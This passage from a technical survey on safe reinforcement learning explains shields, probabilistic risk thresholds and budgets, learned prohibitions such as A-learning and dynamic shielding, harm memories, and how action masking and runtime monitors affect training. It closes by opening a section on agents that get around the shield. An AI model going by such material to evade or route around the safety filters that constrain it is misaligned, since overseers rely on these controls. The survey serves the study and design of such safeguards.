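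With the correct model, the algorithm would have added cell 2 to the dangerous states, and the winning region would have been {0, 1}. A robot starting in either cell could have stayed safe forever by moving left in cell 1 and never moving right in cell 0. If the wind in cell 1 were equally strong, every cell would be dangerous and no shield would exist. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests lowering the safety requirement in that case, if possible.

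In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something that the model rules out, such as an unexpectedly strong gust, the game moves to a "paradise state" in which the agent has already won. They include this state because a shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. After the first such gust, the shield therefore permits every action, even though the robot is now in cell 3. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking, landing, or permitting only the safest available action. In cell 3 the best fallback is "left", which at least gives the robot a chance.

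### A water tank and a submarine

The main worked example in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper is a tank that holds up to 100 litres of hot water. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must neither run dry nor overflow, and whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay in its new position for three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, but the shield needs no information about energy use.

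The algorithm combines the rules and the model into a game with 602 states and finds that the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and fill the tank to its limit. An open valve must stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could leave the tank empty three seconds later. Both limits follow from the rule about valve wear and the flow rates, and neither was written into the specification.

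Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on this tank, on two gridworlds, on a simulated car driving around a block and on the Atari game Seaquest. The gridworld, car and tank shields each took about two seconds or less to compute on an ordinary desktop computer. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules. The player's submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it could not surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The shielded agent never broke either rule and scored about the same as the unshielded one.

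In Seaquest, the shield did nothing about enemy fire, which was not in its specification. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen, but the shield got the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator. Grounding was therefore perfect by design, and a physical submarine would need reliable instruments to match it.

### Before or after the policy chooses

A pre-shield and a post-shield can use the same winning region. The pre-shield acts before the policy chooses an action, and the post-shield acts afterwards. Both keep the agent in the winning region, so they give the same guarantee, but they differ in how the system picks a replacement for a blocked action.

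Suppose in cell 1 the policy gives "right" a probability of 0.7, "stay" 0.2 and "left" 0.1, and the shield blocks "right". With a pre-shield, the policy chooses between the other two actions in their original proportions, so the robot stays with probability 0.67 and moves left with probability 0.33. A simple post-shield replaces every blocked action with a fixed alternative. If that alternative is "left", the robot moves left with probability 0.8 and stays with probability 0.2, although the policy gave "stay" twice the probability of "left". In cell 2 both shields give the same result, because only one action remains.

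Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions instead of a single action, so that a post-shield can stay closer to the policy's preferences. The shield executes the first safe action on the list and chooses one itself only if every listed action is unsafe. In the example, a ranking of "right, stay, left" makes the robot stay.

A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can take a list of forbidden actions as input. Several popular algorithms have versions that can do this, including PPO, the policy-gradient method behind PPO-Lagrangian. A post-shield works with any policy, including a finished one that nobody can modify, and the policy needs no information about the shield. However, if an agent trains behind a post-shield, the designers have to decide whether to credit the reward to the action the agent chose or to the one that replaced it.

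### Accepting a small risk

The safety game treats a likely gust and a once-in-a-century gust the same way, which is too strict for many real systems. Sensors and motors sometimes fail, and if the model lets them fail at any moment, there may be no winning region left. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) replaced the worst case with probabilities and tested this approach on Pac-Man and a service robot problem.

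A probabilistic shield needs a horizon of h steps and a threshold ε. Let x_h(s) be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps from state s, if the agent does everything it can to stay safe. This probability is 1 in unsafe states. In all other states it is 0 when no steps remain, and otherwise

$$x_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{h-1}(s')$$

The sum is the risk of taking action a now and then acting as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if this risk is at most ε. A designer might set the horizon h to the length of a mission or the life of a battery. An infinite horizon would be of little use in many systems, because a tiny risk at every step eventually adds up to near certainty.

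In the row of cells, suppose that the wind blows at full strength with probability 0.1 and otherwise not at all. From cell 2 the robot can avoid all risk by moving left. From cell 3, its best action is also "left", which ends in the hazard with probability 0.1 and otherwise brings it back to cell 2. Staying in cell 2 therefore carries a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because the wind first has to blow the robot into cell 3 and then into the hazard. Moving right from cell 2 carries a risk of 0.19. (There is a 0.1 chance of being blown straight into the hazard, and a 0.9 chance of stopping in cell 3, where the risk is another 0.1.)

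With ε = 0.05, the shield permits "stay" in cell 2 but still blocks "right". The robot has more freedom than before, but it may now end up in cell 3, where even the safest action's risk exceeds the threshold and the shield blocks every action. A probabilistic shield therefore needs a fallback even if its model is perfect.

### Risks that add up

The threshold ε also doesn't limit the agent's total risk. In a thought experiment from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent chooses four times between a harmless action A and a risky action B, and the total probability of harm must not exceed 0.1. If each B causes harm with probability 0.1, a policy that takes B once and A three times meets the limit.

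At the first step, the shield permits B, since the agent could take A from then on and keep its risk at 0.1. If the agent survives, the shield repeats the calculation at the second step. The first risk is now in the past, so it no longer counts, and the shield permits B again. An agent that takes B all four times suffers harm with probability

$$1 - 0.9^4 = 0.3439$$

or about 0.34, more than three times the limit, although the shield approved every action.

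The article discusses two alternatives. A shield could keep track of earlier risks and refuse a second B, but this tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and it penalises the agent for a danger it has already escaped. The shield could instead forbid B altogether, which works here but might leave the agent with no permitted action in other environments. The article acknowledges the drawback of a shield that doesn't track earlier risks but still uses one, so a threshold of 0.05 doesn't guarantee at most one accident in twenty missions.

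### Giving the agent a risk budget

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a method that guarantees a limit on the total risk. The method adds a number q, called the safety level, to the state. The safety level is the largest probability of harm that the agent may still incur, and it starts at the overall limit p.

Before training, the method computes an upper bound β(s) on the lowest achievable risk from each state s, with no limit on the number of steps. An unsafe state has β = 1. In every turn, the agent chooses an action a and also proposes a new budget α(s′) for each state s′ in which it could end up. The shield accepts the choice only if

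$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'$$

The first condition prevents the agent from giving itself more budget on average than it had. The second prevents it from promising a level of safety that no policy could deliver. Together they guarantee that the share of runs that end in harm can't exceed p, whatever the agent learns, because the average budget starts at p and never rises, and every run that ends in harm uses up a budget of 1.

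In the thought experiment, the agent starts with q = 0.1. If it takes B, it must set aside a budget of 1 for the harmful outcome, which has probability 0.1. That uses up 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the budget for the harmless outcome must be zero, and the shield blocks B from then on. With a limit of 0.2, the agent could take B twice and have a budget of about 0.012 left. The method allows random mixtures of actions, so the agent could then take B a third time with a probability of about 12%, which brings its total risk to exactly 0.2.

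So the strict guarantee requires the shield to remember past risks after all, and an agent that has survived B is allowed less risk later. But the agent decides how to divide its budget among possible futures, so it can save risk for the situations where it brings the most reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if β is exact, the best policy behind this shield is also the best of all policies that respect the limit. If β is approximate, it must not be lower than the exact value. The usual method of computing such values approaches them from below, so stopping early would void the guarantee. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant called interval iteration, which also provides an upper bound.

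The experiments compared the shield with ordinary PPO and two constrained methods, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, on a data-buffering task, four gridworld tasks and a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states. The limits on total risk ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agents stayed within the limit during and after training, and earned clearly more reward than the two constrained methods, which seemed to learn the constraint but did not reach a good reward in every task. The shielded agents learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO in most tasks, and much more slowly in two tasks with a bridge over lava, where the fastest route is also the dangerous one.

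"Strict" here means that the limit holds. With p = 0.05, up to one episode in twenty may still end on a bomb, during or after training. The guarantee also requires knowing exactly the probabilities that matter for safety, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Some of the latest methods try to work without a complete model. *ProSh* (2025) learns an estimate of the risk, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. It reports considerably safer training than with a shield that checks each step separately.

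### Two drone demonstrations

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates both kinds of shield on a simulated drone that must deliver a package in a small gridworld. Könighofer and Bloem, who helped invent shields, co-wrote the paper, and its demonstrations are illustrations more than independent tests. In both demonstrations, the agent trains with a version of PPO that accepts lists of forbidden actions, so the shields act before the policy chooses.

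In the first demonstration, the drone shares the grid with buildings and a second drone. The agent receives a reward for delivering the package, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. The shield's model treats the second drone as an opponent that tries to collide, so the guarantee holds however that drone behaves. In results averaged over five training runs, the shielded agent never collided and learned to deliver the package in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar reward, but it collided many times during training. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* plots these collisions over 100,000 time steps on a scale that runs to 1,500, but gives no exact total.

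The absence of collisions was expected because the proof guarantees it as long as the simulation fits the model. The faster learning is more informative. The shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

In the second demonstration there is only one drone, but there is wind. Each cell has its own wind direction, and with a probability of 5% the wind moves the drone one cell that way. The shields look 20 steps ahead and use thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The training curves, which cover 400,000 time steps, show fewer collisions with buildings the lower the threshold is. The reward follows a different order:

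| Shield | Route the agent learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | lower than with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 |
| ε = 0.05 or 0.03 | between the buildings, at a slightly greater distance | highest, and learned fastest |
| ε = 0 | all the way around the building | lower than with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 |

With a threshold of zero, the shield blocks every action after which the drone could no longer rule out a crash, however unlikely, within the next 20 steps. The agent then can't fly through the gap between the buildings and has to take the detour. A threshold of 0.03 is high enough to let it use the gap. Since these are the forgetful shields from the thought experiment, neither 0.03 nor 0.05 is an upper limit on the share of deliveries that end in a crash.

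## Can an agent learn prohibitions from harm without gradients?

In the row of five cells, the shield's designers knew where the hazard was and how far the wind could blow the robot. An agent without this knowledge can learn the same list of forbidden actions if it survives enough accidents to complete it. It can remove actions from a list, infer a small model from logged runs, or keep a permanent record of pain. None of these methods changes the policy's parameters, although the policy may also be learning its task by gradients.

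### Crossing actions off a list

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) describes the simplest method, A-learning, which is designed for agents that see only part of their surroundings. The agent observes features of a state, which are true-or-false facts such as "there is an edge ahead". It receives no reward, only an aversive signal that is on when something bad happens and off otherwise.

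The agent keeps a list P of allowed pairs, each made up of a feature and an action. At first, the list contains every possible pair. An action is allowed in a state as long as at least one visible feature is still paired with it. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. The agent picks any allowed action and carries it out.
2. If it receives an aversive signal, or ends up in a state with no allowed actions (a blocked state), the algorithm deletes the pairs that link this action to the features the agent saw when it chose the action. The task then restarts.
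3. Otherwise the agent continues from the new state.

The algorithm never puts a pair back.

The rule about blocked states has the same effect as the shield's backward computation. Suppose each of the five cells has its own feature and the wind is the same as before. Every action in cell 3 can end in the hazard, so the robot eventually crashes once with each of the three actions, and cell 3 is then blocked. After that, if the robot chooses "stay" in cell 2 and the wind carries it to cell 3, the algorithm deletes "stay" in cell 2 without another crash. It deletes "right" in cell 1 in the same way, and "right" in cell 2 either in this way or after a crash. The remaining actions in each cell are exactly those the shield permitted. A-learning finds them without a model of the wind, but only after three or four crashes, whereas the shield avoided crashes by using a correct model.

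The algorithm only deletes pairs from a finite list, so the list must eventually stop changing. Ameloot calls this final list the fixpoint, written P\*. Each accident removes at least one pair, because the agent could take the action only if some visible feature still allowed it. The number of accidents therefore can't exceed the number of features times the number of actions.

Ameloot uses the idea of a strategy to prove two things about the fixpoint. A strategy is a set of state-action pairs that allows at least one action in the starting state. No action it allows can lead to an aversive signal or to a state where it allows no action.

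- If a strategy exists, A-learning never deletes any part of it. Consider the first pair of the strategy that the algorithm might delete. Its action can't have caused an aversive signal. It also can't have led to a blocked state, because the strategy allows an action there and all its other pairs are still on the list. So there is no first deletion.
- If the starting state still has an allowed action at the fixpoint, every later run from there avoids harm, since any harm would delete another pair.

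Ameloot contrasts this with learning from average reward. In his example, action a always gives a reward of 1, while action b alternates between 5 for 800 uses and −10 for the next 800. When he simulated Q-learning with a fixed step size, its estimate for b kept rising and falling with the rewards. A-learning deletes b after the first loss, if that loss counts as an aversive signal. Ameloot relates the idea to a 1994 algorithm by Heger, which remembers the worst outcome each action has ever had.

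The guarantee has practical gaps. Somebody has to restart the agent, because it may be stuck in a pit it can't leave. Nobody can be sure that the list has stopped changing either, since a long period without changes may only mean that a rare gust hasn't come yet.

The limit on accidents can also be very high. In the one task Ameloot analyses in detail, an agent on a grid must reach a series of targets, and the only harm is being late. Each feature combines the distance and direction to the target with the time left. He proves a strategy exists for every starting position. But on a 10-by-10 grid with a time limit of 19 steps, there are 7,220 features and nine actions, so the list has about 65,000 pairs. Ameloot reports no experiment with A-learning, so it's unclear how many pairs an agent would have to lose in practice.

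### When two places look alike

A-learning can ban harmless actions because it classifies situations by their features. Suppose a robot can go forward or turn back, and can sense only two features: whether the surface ahead is shiny and whether it is outdoors.

| Place | What the robot sees | Going forward | After one accident at the pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a pond | shiny, outdoors | harmful | banned |
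| Polished hallway | shiny | harmless | banned |
| Lawn | outdoors | harmless | banned |

When the robot drives into the pond, the algorithm can't determine which of the two features mattered, so it deletes "forward" for both. From then on, the robot can only turn back, wherever it is.

A third sensor, for grass, would let the robot keep driving on the lawn, because "grass" would still allow it to go forward. However, the robot would then also drive into a second pond surrounded by grass, and that accident would bar it from the lawn after all.

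None of this contradicts Ameloot's proofs, which cover only actions that are safe *every* time the agent sees a given feature. Going forward is not safe every time the surface is shiny, so the designers have to choose features that distinguish ponds from hallways before learning starts. Ameloot notes that adding a feature later is difficult, because the new feature would at first allow every action, and the agent would have to unlearn the wrong ones.

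### Inferring a model from logged runs

Another way to group situations is by what happens next. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) record the agent's runs, infer an automaton from them, and use the safety game described earlier to compute a shield from the automaton. They repeat this throughout training, so the shield changes as they record more runs. Meanwhile, the policy learns by ordinary gradient methods (PPO or DQN).

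The inference starts with a tree with one branch for each sequence of actions in the log. A variant of the RPNI algorithm then merges points of the tree whenever the log contains no contradiction between them. Suppose that in one run a robot goes left, then forward, then forward again, and hits a wall. In another run it goes right and then forward, and the log ends there. Both runs continue with a harmless "forward" after the first move, so the algorithm can merge the two points reached by that move. The merged automaton predicts that another "forward" in the second run would also cause a crash. The shield then blocks that move, although the robot has never tried it there.

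The prediction may be wrong. The original algorithm merges as much as it can, and in this example it would merge the starting point as well, since nothing in the log contradicts that. The shield would then block a second "forward" everywhere. Waga and colleagues therefore made two changes:

- **Merging requires evidence.** Two points must share a stretch of identical actions and outcomes that is longer than a set threshold. If the threshold rules out merging on the basis of a single shared step, the algorithm keeps the two points in the example apart. The threshold is at most five steps and is higher when episodes are short, which is usually the case early in training.
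- **The shield permits untried actions.** An ordinary shield would block an action if the model had no information about its results. Here the model treats the unknown result as safe, since the agent would otherwise never explore.

The shield is therefore optimistic and adds most of its prohibitions after an accident. Waga and colleagues prove that it keeps the agent safe once the automaton correctly covers the real system. They assume that the same moves by the agent and environment always have the same result, and removed most of the randomness from their test tasks to make this true.

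The experiments compared dynamic shielding with plain reinforcement learning and with safe padding, an older method that also learns a model but doesn't merge situations. They covered seven tasks: the water tank from the earlier work on shields, three small grids, a simulated car in a square arena, a 3D robot on a sidewalk, and a racing car. Each method was used to train 30 controllers per task. Dynamic shielding had the fewest harmful training episodes in all seven tasks. In the racing game, it had about 77% fewer than plain learning and about 70% fewer than safe padding.

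In a 5-by-5 grid with a second robot that moves at random, the number of collisions only fell from 6,996 to 5,623. Training took 100,000 steps, so the agent still hit a wall or the other robot about once every 18 steps.

The finished controllers were sometimes worse than those trained without a shield. The table shows averages for the best controller from each run:

| Task | Reward without shield | Reward with dynamic shield | Safe episodes without shield | Safe episodes with dynamic shield |
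|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with second robot | 0.37 | 0.07 | 80% | 73% |
| Sidewalk | 0.93 | 0.67 | 93% | 89% |
| Taxi | −147.61 | −92.93 | 57% | 100% |
| Car racing | 375.53 | 622.07 | 100% | 100% |

Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked useful exploration in the first two tasks because it treated some harmless moves as similar to harmful ones. Blocking bad moves apparently helped the agent reach the goal faster in car racing and in the taxi task, where it must avoid barriers and wrong pick-ups. The shield added at most about two and a half hours of computing time.

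This method learns only how actions lead to harm. People still have to define the harm, such as entering the roadway, and choose the shield's inputs. On the sidewalk, these inputs are a few facts, such as whether the robot is in the roadway, that hand-written code derives from the colours of certain pixels. The shield can confuse two places that produce the same facts, but it can distinguish them if different moves led there.

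### A permanent record and a safety trace

A-learning's flags and the shield's blocks are all-or-nothing. The harm memory in *Nociception as a Control Primitive* works in degrees. As described earlier, it stores the worst harm signal P(z) so far for each situation z, and this peak never fades. The memory also has a safety trace U(z), which grows when the agent visits the situation without harm:

$$U_{t+1}(z) = (1-\lambda_{\text{dec}})\,U_t(z) + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\,\big(1-i_t(z)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[z \text{ visited}]$$

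Here i is the harm signal, λ_rec sets how much each uneventful visit adds, and λ_dec sets how fast the trace fades. Both harm and safety also spread to similar situations. If K(z, y) measures how close situations z and y are, on a scale from 0 to 1, the values after spreading are

$$\bar P_t(z) = \max_{y} K(z,y)\,P_t(y), \qquad \bar U_t(z) = \max_{y} K(z,y)\,U_t(y)$$

The avoidance signal is the weighted difference between them, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

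$$\rho_t(z) = \min\big\{1,\ \max\{0,\ w_P\,\bar P_t(z) - w_U\,\bar U_t(z)\}\big\}$$

The weights w_P and w_U set how much harm and safety count.

Suppose both weights are 1, both λ values are 0.1, and there are no similar situations nearby. A single injury of strength 0.8 raises avoidance to about 0.8. Avoidance falls to about 0.4 after five harmless visits and to zero after 16. If the agent then stays away for ten steps, avoidance returns to about 0.5 without a new injury, because the safety trace fades while the record of the injury is permanent.

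### Knees, a care robot and a fleet with hidden defects

The results in *Nociception as a Control Primitive* all come from simulations. The best-known one concerns 2,000 simulated knees and uses a simpler memory than the one above. An agent works as a floor layer from the age of 16 until 65 at the latest. Once a year it chooses a mix of eight types of working day, where a_j is the share of type j:

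$$\max_a \sum_j a_j\,\hat{y}_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j a_j\,\hat{c}_j \le \tau$$

The agent has no neural network and learns only by recording what each type of work felt like. For each type, it has an estimate of a day's output, ŷ, and a remembered pain, ĉ, which is zero for work it has never tried. It looks for the mix of work with the highest output that keeps total pain at or below a fixed ceiling τ. The best-paid work involves kneeling, which also wears the joint most. The career ends when no available mix produces at least half the output of a healthy worker.

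| Agent | Works until age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels pain but forgets it after each period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels pain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Feels nothing but spares the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Pain without memory lengthened careers by only about one year, or as little as half a year depending on how the software broke ties between equally good mixes. The pain stops when the agent switches away from the harmful work, so without a memory the agent soon goes back. Agents without memory went back to heavy work an average of 6.6 times per career, while those with memory never did. Compared with no pain, pain with memory lengthened 69.3% of careers and shortened none, although 23.1% of agents produced less in total.

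An agent that spared its knee from the start worked almost two years longer than the one that learned from pain, but produced less. *Nociception as a Control Primitive* doesn't accept this agent as a fair baseline because a newcomer doesn't know which work is gentle, but a designer often does and can write the rule in advance. In another run, where a work rule limited kneeling for everyone, feeling and remembering pain *shortened* careers by an average of 1.02 years, and 43.6% of the agents lost working time. The value of learning a prohibition from pain therefore depends heavily on whether somebody has already supplied a good one.

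Adding memory to a harm signal shortened the life of a simulated care robot that lifts patients. The robot lasted 51.5 months without a harm signal, 323.3 months with one, and 289.2 months when it also remembered past signals. It can calculate the strain of every activity from its motor readings, including activities it hasn't tried, so it didn't need memory to find gentler work, and memory only made it more cautious than necessary.

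The strongest evidence for memory comes from a fleet of machines that choose among eight classes of work. Each machine has a hidden defect that makes one class dangerous, and the third incident destroys it. PPO trained the machines' policies beforehand, and the weights stay fixed during each machine's life. The fleet typically lost 15% of its machines when they had both the harm signal and the memory, 53% without the memory, and 55% without the signal. With a hand-written rule based on the one-shot memory, it lost none.

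The fleet was designed to meet the conditions under which the theory predicts that memory helps, although the rise in risk after a first incident comes from hard drive data. Results also varied across training runs, and only 8 of 18 got losses below 15%. In a smaller replication with a different training method, machines without the memory survived too, apparently by using other inputs, such as their own previous actions, as a substitute. An agent in this fleet therefore has to retain the lesson somehow, but not necessarily in a separate record.

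The paper warns that its bug fixes tended to strengthen the effect being sought. As a safeguard, the severity of knee wear was chosen by comparing the results with disability pensions among Swedish construction workers. This makes the knee model more plausible, but the experiments did not test the memory on a physical robot.

### When the memory feeds the reward

An agent can also use a stored record of danger in gradient learning. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the same 3D sidewalk task. Entering the road ends the episode without a penalty, so the agent gets no direct signal that it did something wrong.

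A "parent" therefore gives the agent a few short image sequences that show danger developing. A network turns the agent's last three images into a list of numbers e and compares it with each stored memory M(i) by cosine similarity:

$$K = \frac{e(s_t, s_{t-1}, s_{t-2})\cdot M(i)}{\lVert e(s_t, s_{t-1}, s_{t-2})\rVert\,\lVert M(i)\rVert}$$

The agent's reward includes a penalty that grows as its recent behaviour more closely resembles a remembered danger. The agent then learns to avoid the danger through ordinary reward learning. If the policy were frozen, a new memory would change the reward but not the agent's next action, so enforcement still depends on gradient updates. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues had the same limitation.

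Remembering sequences may help an agent distinguish places that look alike. Sanchez and colleagues point out that a car that remembers only single images might learn to fear other vehicles and avoid traffic altogether. A sequence can show how another vehicle becomes dangerous. They report that their agent learned to avoid the road, and that changing its fear threshold produced a range of behaviour that they compare to anxiety disorders. The method assumes that the parent is completely reliable, so an error in the parent's example would give the agent a mistaken fear.

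### The first accident

An agent that learns from its own harm must be harmed before it can learn. A-learning gives no protection from an action until that action has led to an aversive signal or a blocked state. Dynamic shielding can prevent some accidents by merging situations, but it has to generalise from accidents that have already happened. In the case of the knees, *Nociception as a Control Primitive* proves that an agent can learn how quickly its body wears only by causing some wear.

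Learning from an accident is acceptable if the first one is mild. In the fleet, a machine can survive two incidents, so it can learn from the first. If the first incident destroys the machine, it can't use what it remembers. In the work of Sanchez and colleagues, the parent's examples avoid this problem because the first warning comes from someone else. Language models that write rules for themselves also depend on receiving a warning.

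### What permanent bans cost

A ban that never expires also makes every false alarm permanent. Suppose a harmless action sets off the harm sensor by mistake with probability q each time the agent takes it, and a single alarm leads to a ban. The chance that the action is still allowed after n uses is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With q = 0.001, this probability is 37% after 1,000 uses and less than 1% after 5,000. The agent takes its most useful actions most often, so it loses them first. Each ban can also leave a state with no allowed actions, and A-learning then bans the actions that lead there. Its convergence proof still holds, but if every action can cause a false alarm and the agent runs for long enough, it ends up with no allowed action in any starting state and can't begin the task.

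Waiting for two alarms before banning an action delays bans on harmless actions but doesn't prevent them. With the same error rate, the agent would have a 26% chance of banning a harmless action within 1,000 uses and a 96% chance within 5,000. It would also have to suffer every real harm twice before banning the action that caused it.

To correct a wrong ban, the agent needs evidence that the action is harmless, but the ban keeps it from collecting that evidence. In A-learning only a person could restore a deleted pair. Dynamic shielding can lift a ban by itself, because each new automaton has to agree with the whole log, and a contradiction elsewhere in the log may force it to separate two situations that an earlier automaton wrongly merged. But the shield still stops the agent from testing the banned action directly, and Waga and colleagues acknowledge that the log may therefore never be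 complete.

The safety trace in the nociceptive memory is meant to solve this problem, but it grows only when the agent visits the situation or a similar one. This works because the memory is advisory, so the policy can still return occasionally and find that nothing happens. Turning the memory into an enforced mask would prevent those return visits. Only harmless visits to similar situations could then lift a mistaken ban, and without them the ban would be permanent.

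## What happens to a learner whose actions are blocked?

A ban also changes what the policy learns, whether or not the ban is correct. The agent may learn its task sooner because it wastes no time on accidents. But it gets no experience of the blocked actions, so it may not avoid them if somebody later switches the shield off.

### The shield as part of the environment

Suppose the robot in the row of five cells trains with a post-shield that replaces every blocked action with "left". In cell 1 the shield blocks "right", so a robot that chooses "right" there moves left. The learning algorithm needs no information about the shield, because in its data "right" in cell 1 has the same results as "left".

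*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* turns this into a definition. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the agent chooses a in state s. The agent then learns in a "filtered MDP" with these transition probabilities and rewards:

$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)),\qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

With the filter in place, the next state and the reward still depend only on the current state and the chosen action, so the filter and the environment together form another MDP. Any algorithm that converges on all MDPs with bounded rewards will converge on this one. The same is true when the filter has a memory, such as a risk budget, if the designers include that memory in the state.

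The paper also proves that the best policy in the filtered MDP, run through the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails. The result requires a perfect filter, one that changes an action only if the action would leave the largest possible safe region. With an overcautious filter, the algorithm still converges, but only to the best policy the filter allows, as with the drone that had to fly around a building. The theorem only preserves guarantees the learning algorithm already has, and algorithms that use deep networks usually have few.

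The convergence argument fails if the shield changes during training. Suppose engineers discover that the wind is weaker than they assumed, and the shield starts to permit "right" in cell 1. The same choice in the same cell now has different results, so the agent's old estimates are out of date. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore limits its convergence claim to shields whose corrections stay fixed. An agent may still learn well with dynamic shielding, which repeatedly infers a new automaton, but the proof does not guarantee it. If the shield eventually stops changing, the argument applies from then on.

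### What a mask does to the gradient

An agent trained with action masking never chooses a blocked action, but its network still computes a score for that action. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows how training affects that score.

In their example, four actions have a score of 1 each, so the softmax gives each a probability of 0.25. The agent takes the first action and receives a return of 1. The gradient with respect to the four scores is

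$$(0.75,\ -0.25,\ -0.25,\ -0.25)$$

so the update raises the score of the first action and lowers the other three. Now suppose a mask forbids the third action by replacing its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. The other three actions have a probability of one third each, and the gradient becomes

$$(0.67,\ -0.33,\ 0,\ -0.33)$$

The third entry is zero because the mask replaced the original score with a constant, so a small change to that score has no effect. Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting gradient is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

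The agent therefore learns nothing about the blocked action in that state, good or bad. After one update in the example, the blocked action still has its old score, while two of the permitted actions have lower ones. If someone removed the mask at this point, the blocked action would be the second most likely choice. (In a real network its score can also drift, because the same weights produce the scores of other actions and in other states.)

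Huang and Ontañón tested masking in a small strategy game in which a worker gathers resources. Many possible orders are invalid, such as an order to an empty cell. On the smallest map, a randomly chosen cell contains a usable unit with a probability of 0.125, and on the largest, 0.0034. They compared masks with penalties for invalid orders, and also took the mask away from trained agents. The table shows average returns over four training runs, with the best of four penalty settings (including zero) for each map:

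| Map | Mask | Best penalty setting | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Without their masks, the agents still gathered resources, but on the two largest maps they selected an invalid unit at least 150 times in an episode of at most 200 moves. An invalid action in this game only wastes a turn, but the same behavior would have been disastrous if the blocked actions had been harmful.

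They also tried a naive version, which samples actions through the mask but computes the gradient as if there were no mask. This does lower the blocked action's score in the example above. The naive version earned similar returns, but on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking, and its policy changed much more abruptly between updates.

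### Which action gets the credit?

If a shield corrects an action after the policy has chosen it, the training data can contain either the chosen action or the executed one. This is true whether the shield substitutes any safe action or the closest safe one, methods that the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls action replacement and action projection.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends attaching the reward to the executed action. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), this works only for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that another controller selected. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn from their own choices, so the data must include the action they chose.

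With REINFORCE, recording the action the shield executes instead of the one the agent chose can make the agent prefer a blocked action. Suppose the agent picks "left" or "right" with equal probability, the shield turns both into "left", and the return is −1 either way. If the data contain the chosen actions, the updates cancel out on average, as they should, because the choice made no difference. If the data always contain "left", the first update with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the score of "left" by 0.05 and raises the score of "right" by the same amount. The agent comes to prefer "right", the blocked action, because the negative return is always attributed to "left". A positive return would have the opposite effect.

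Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared training on the agent's chosen actions with training on the executed actions in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, which covered 880 agents. Many of these trained behind a runtime monitor, which overrides unsafe commands as a post-shield does. In one task, the agent had to keep a pendulum upright for a maximum return of 1,000. PPO agents scored about 988 when the data contained their chosen actions, whether the monitor was on or off in the final test. When the data contained the executed actions, they scored 851 with the monitor and 307 without it. Agents trained with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, scored about 984 in every case. Hamilton and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results to a lack of exploration near the safety limits, but the mismatch between the chosen and recorded actions may be enough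 to explain them.

Recording the chosen action also has a drawback, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. If a filter limits a car to 50 km/h, an agent that chooses 51 and one that chooses 150 both drive at 50 and get the same reward, so nothing in the data favours the lower speed. This is harmless as long as the filter stays on. Designers can break the tie by applying a small penalty whenever the filter intervenes.

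### Agents that ignore the shield and agents that get around it

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, asked which algorithms take interventions into account when they plan. They add one function to the ordinary MDP:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

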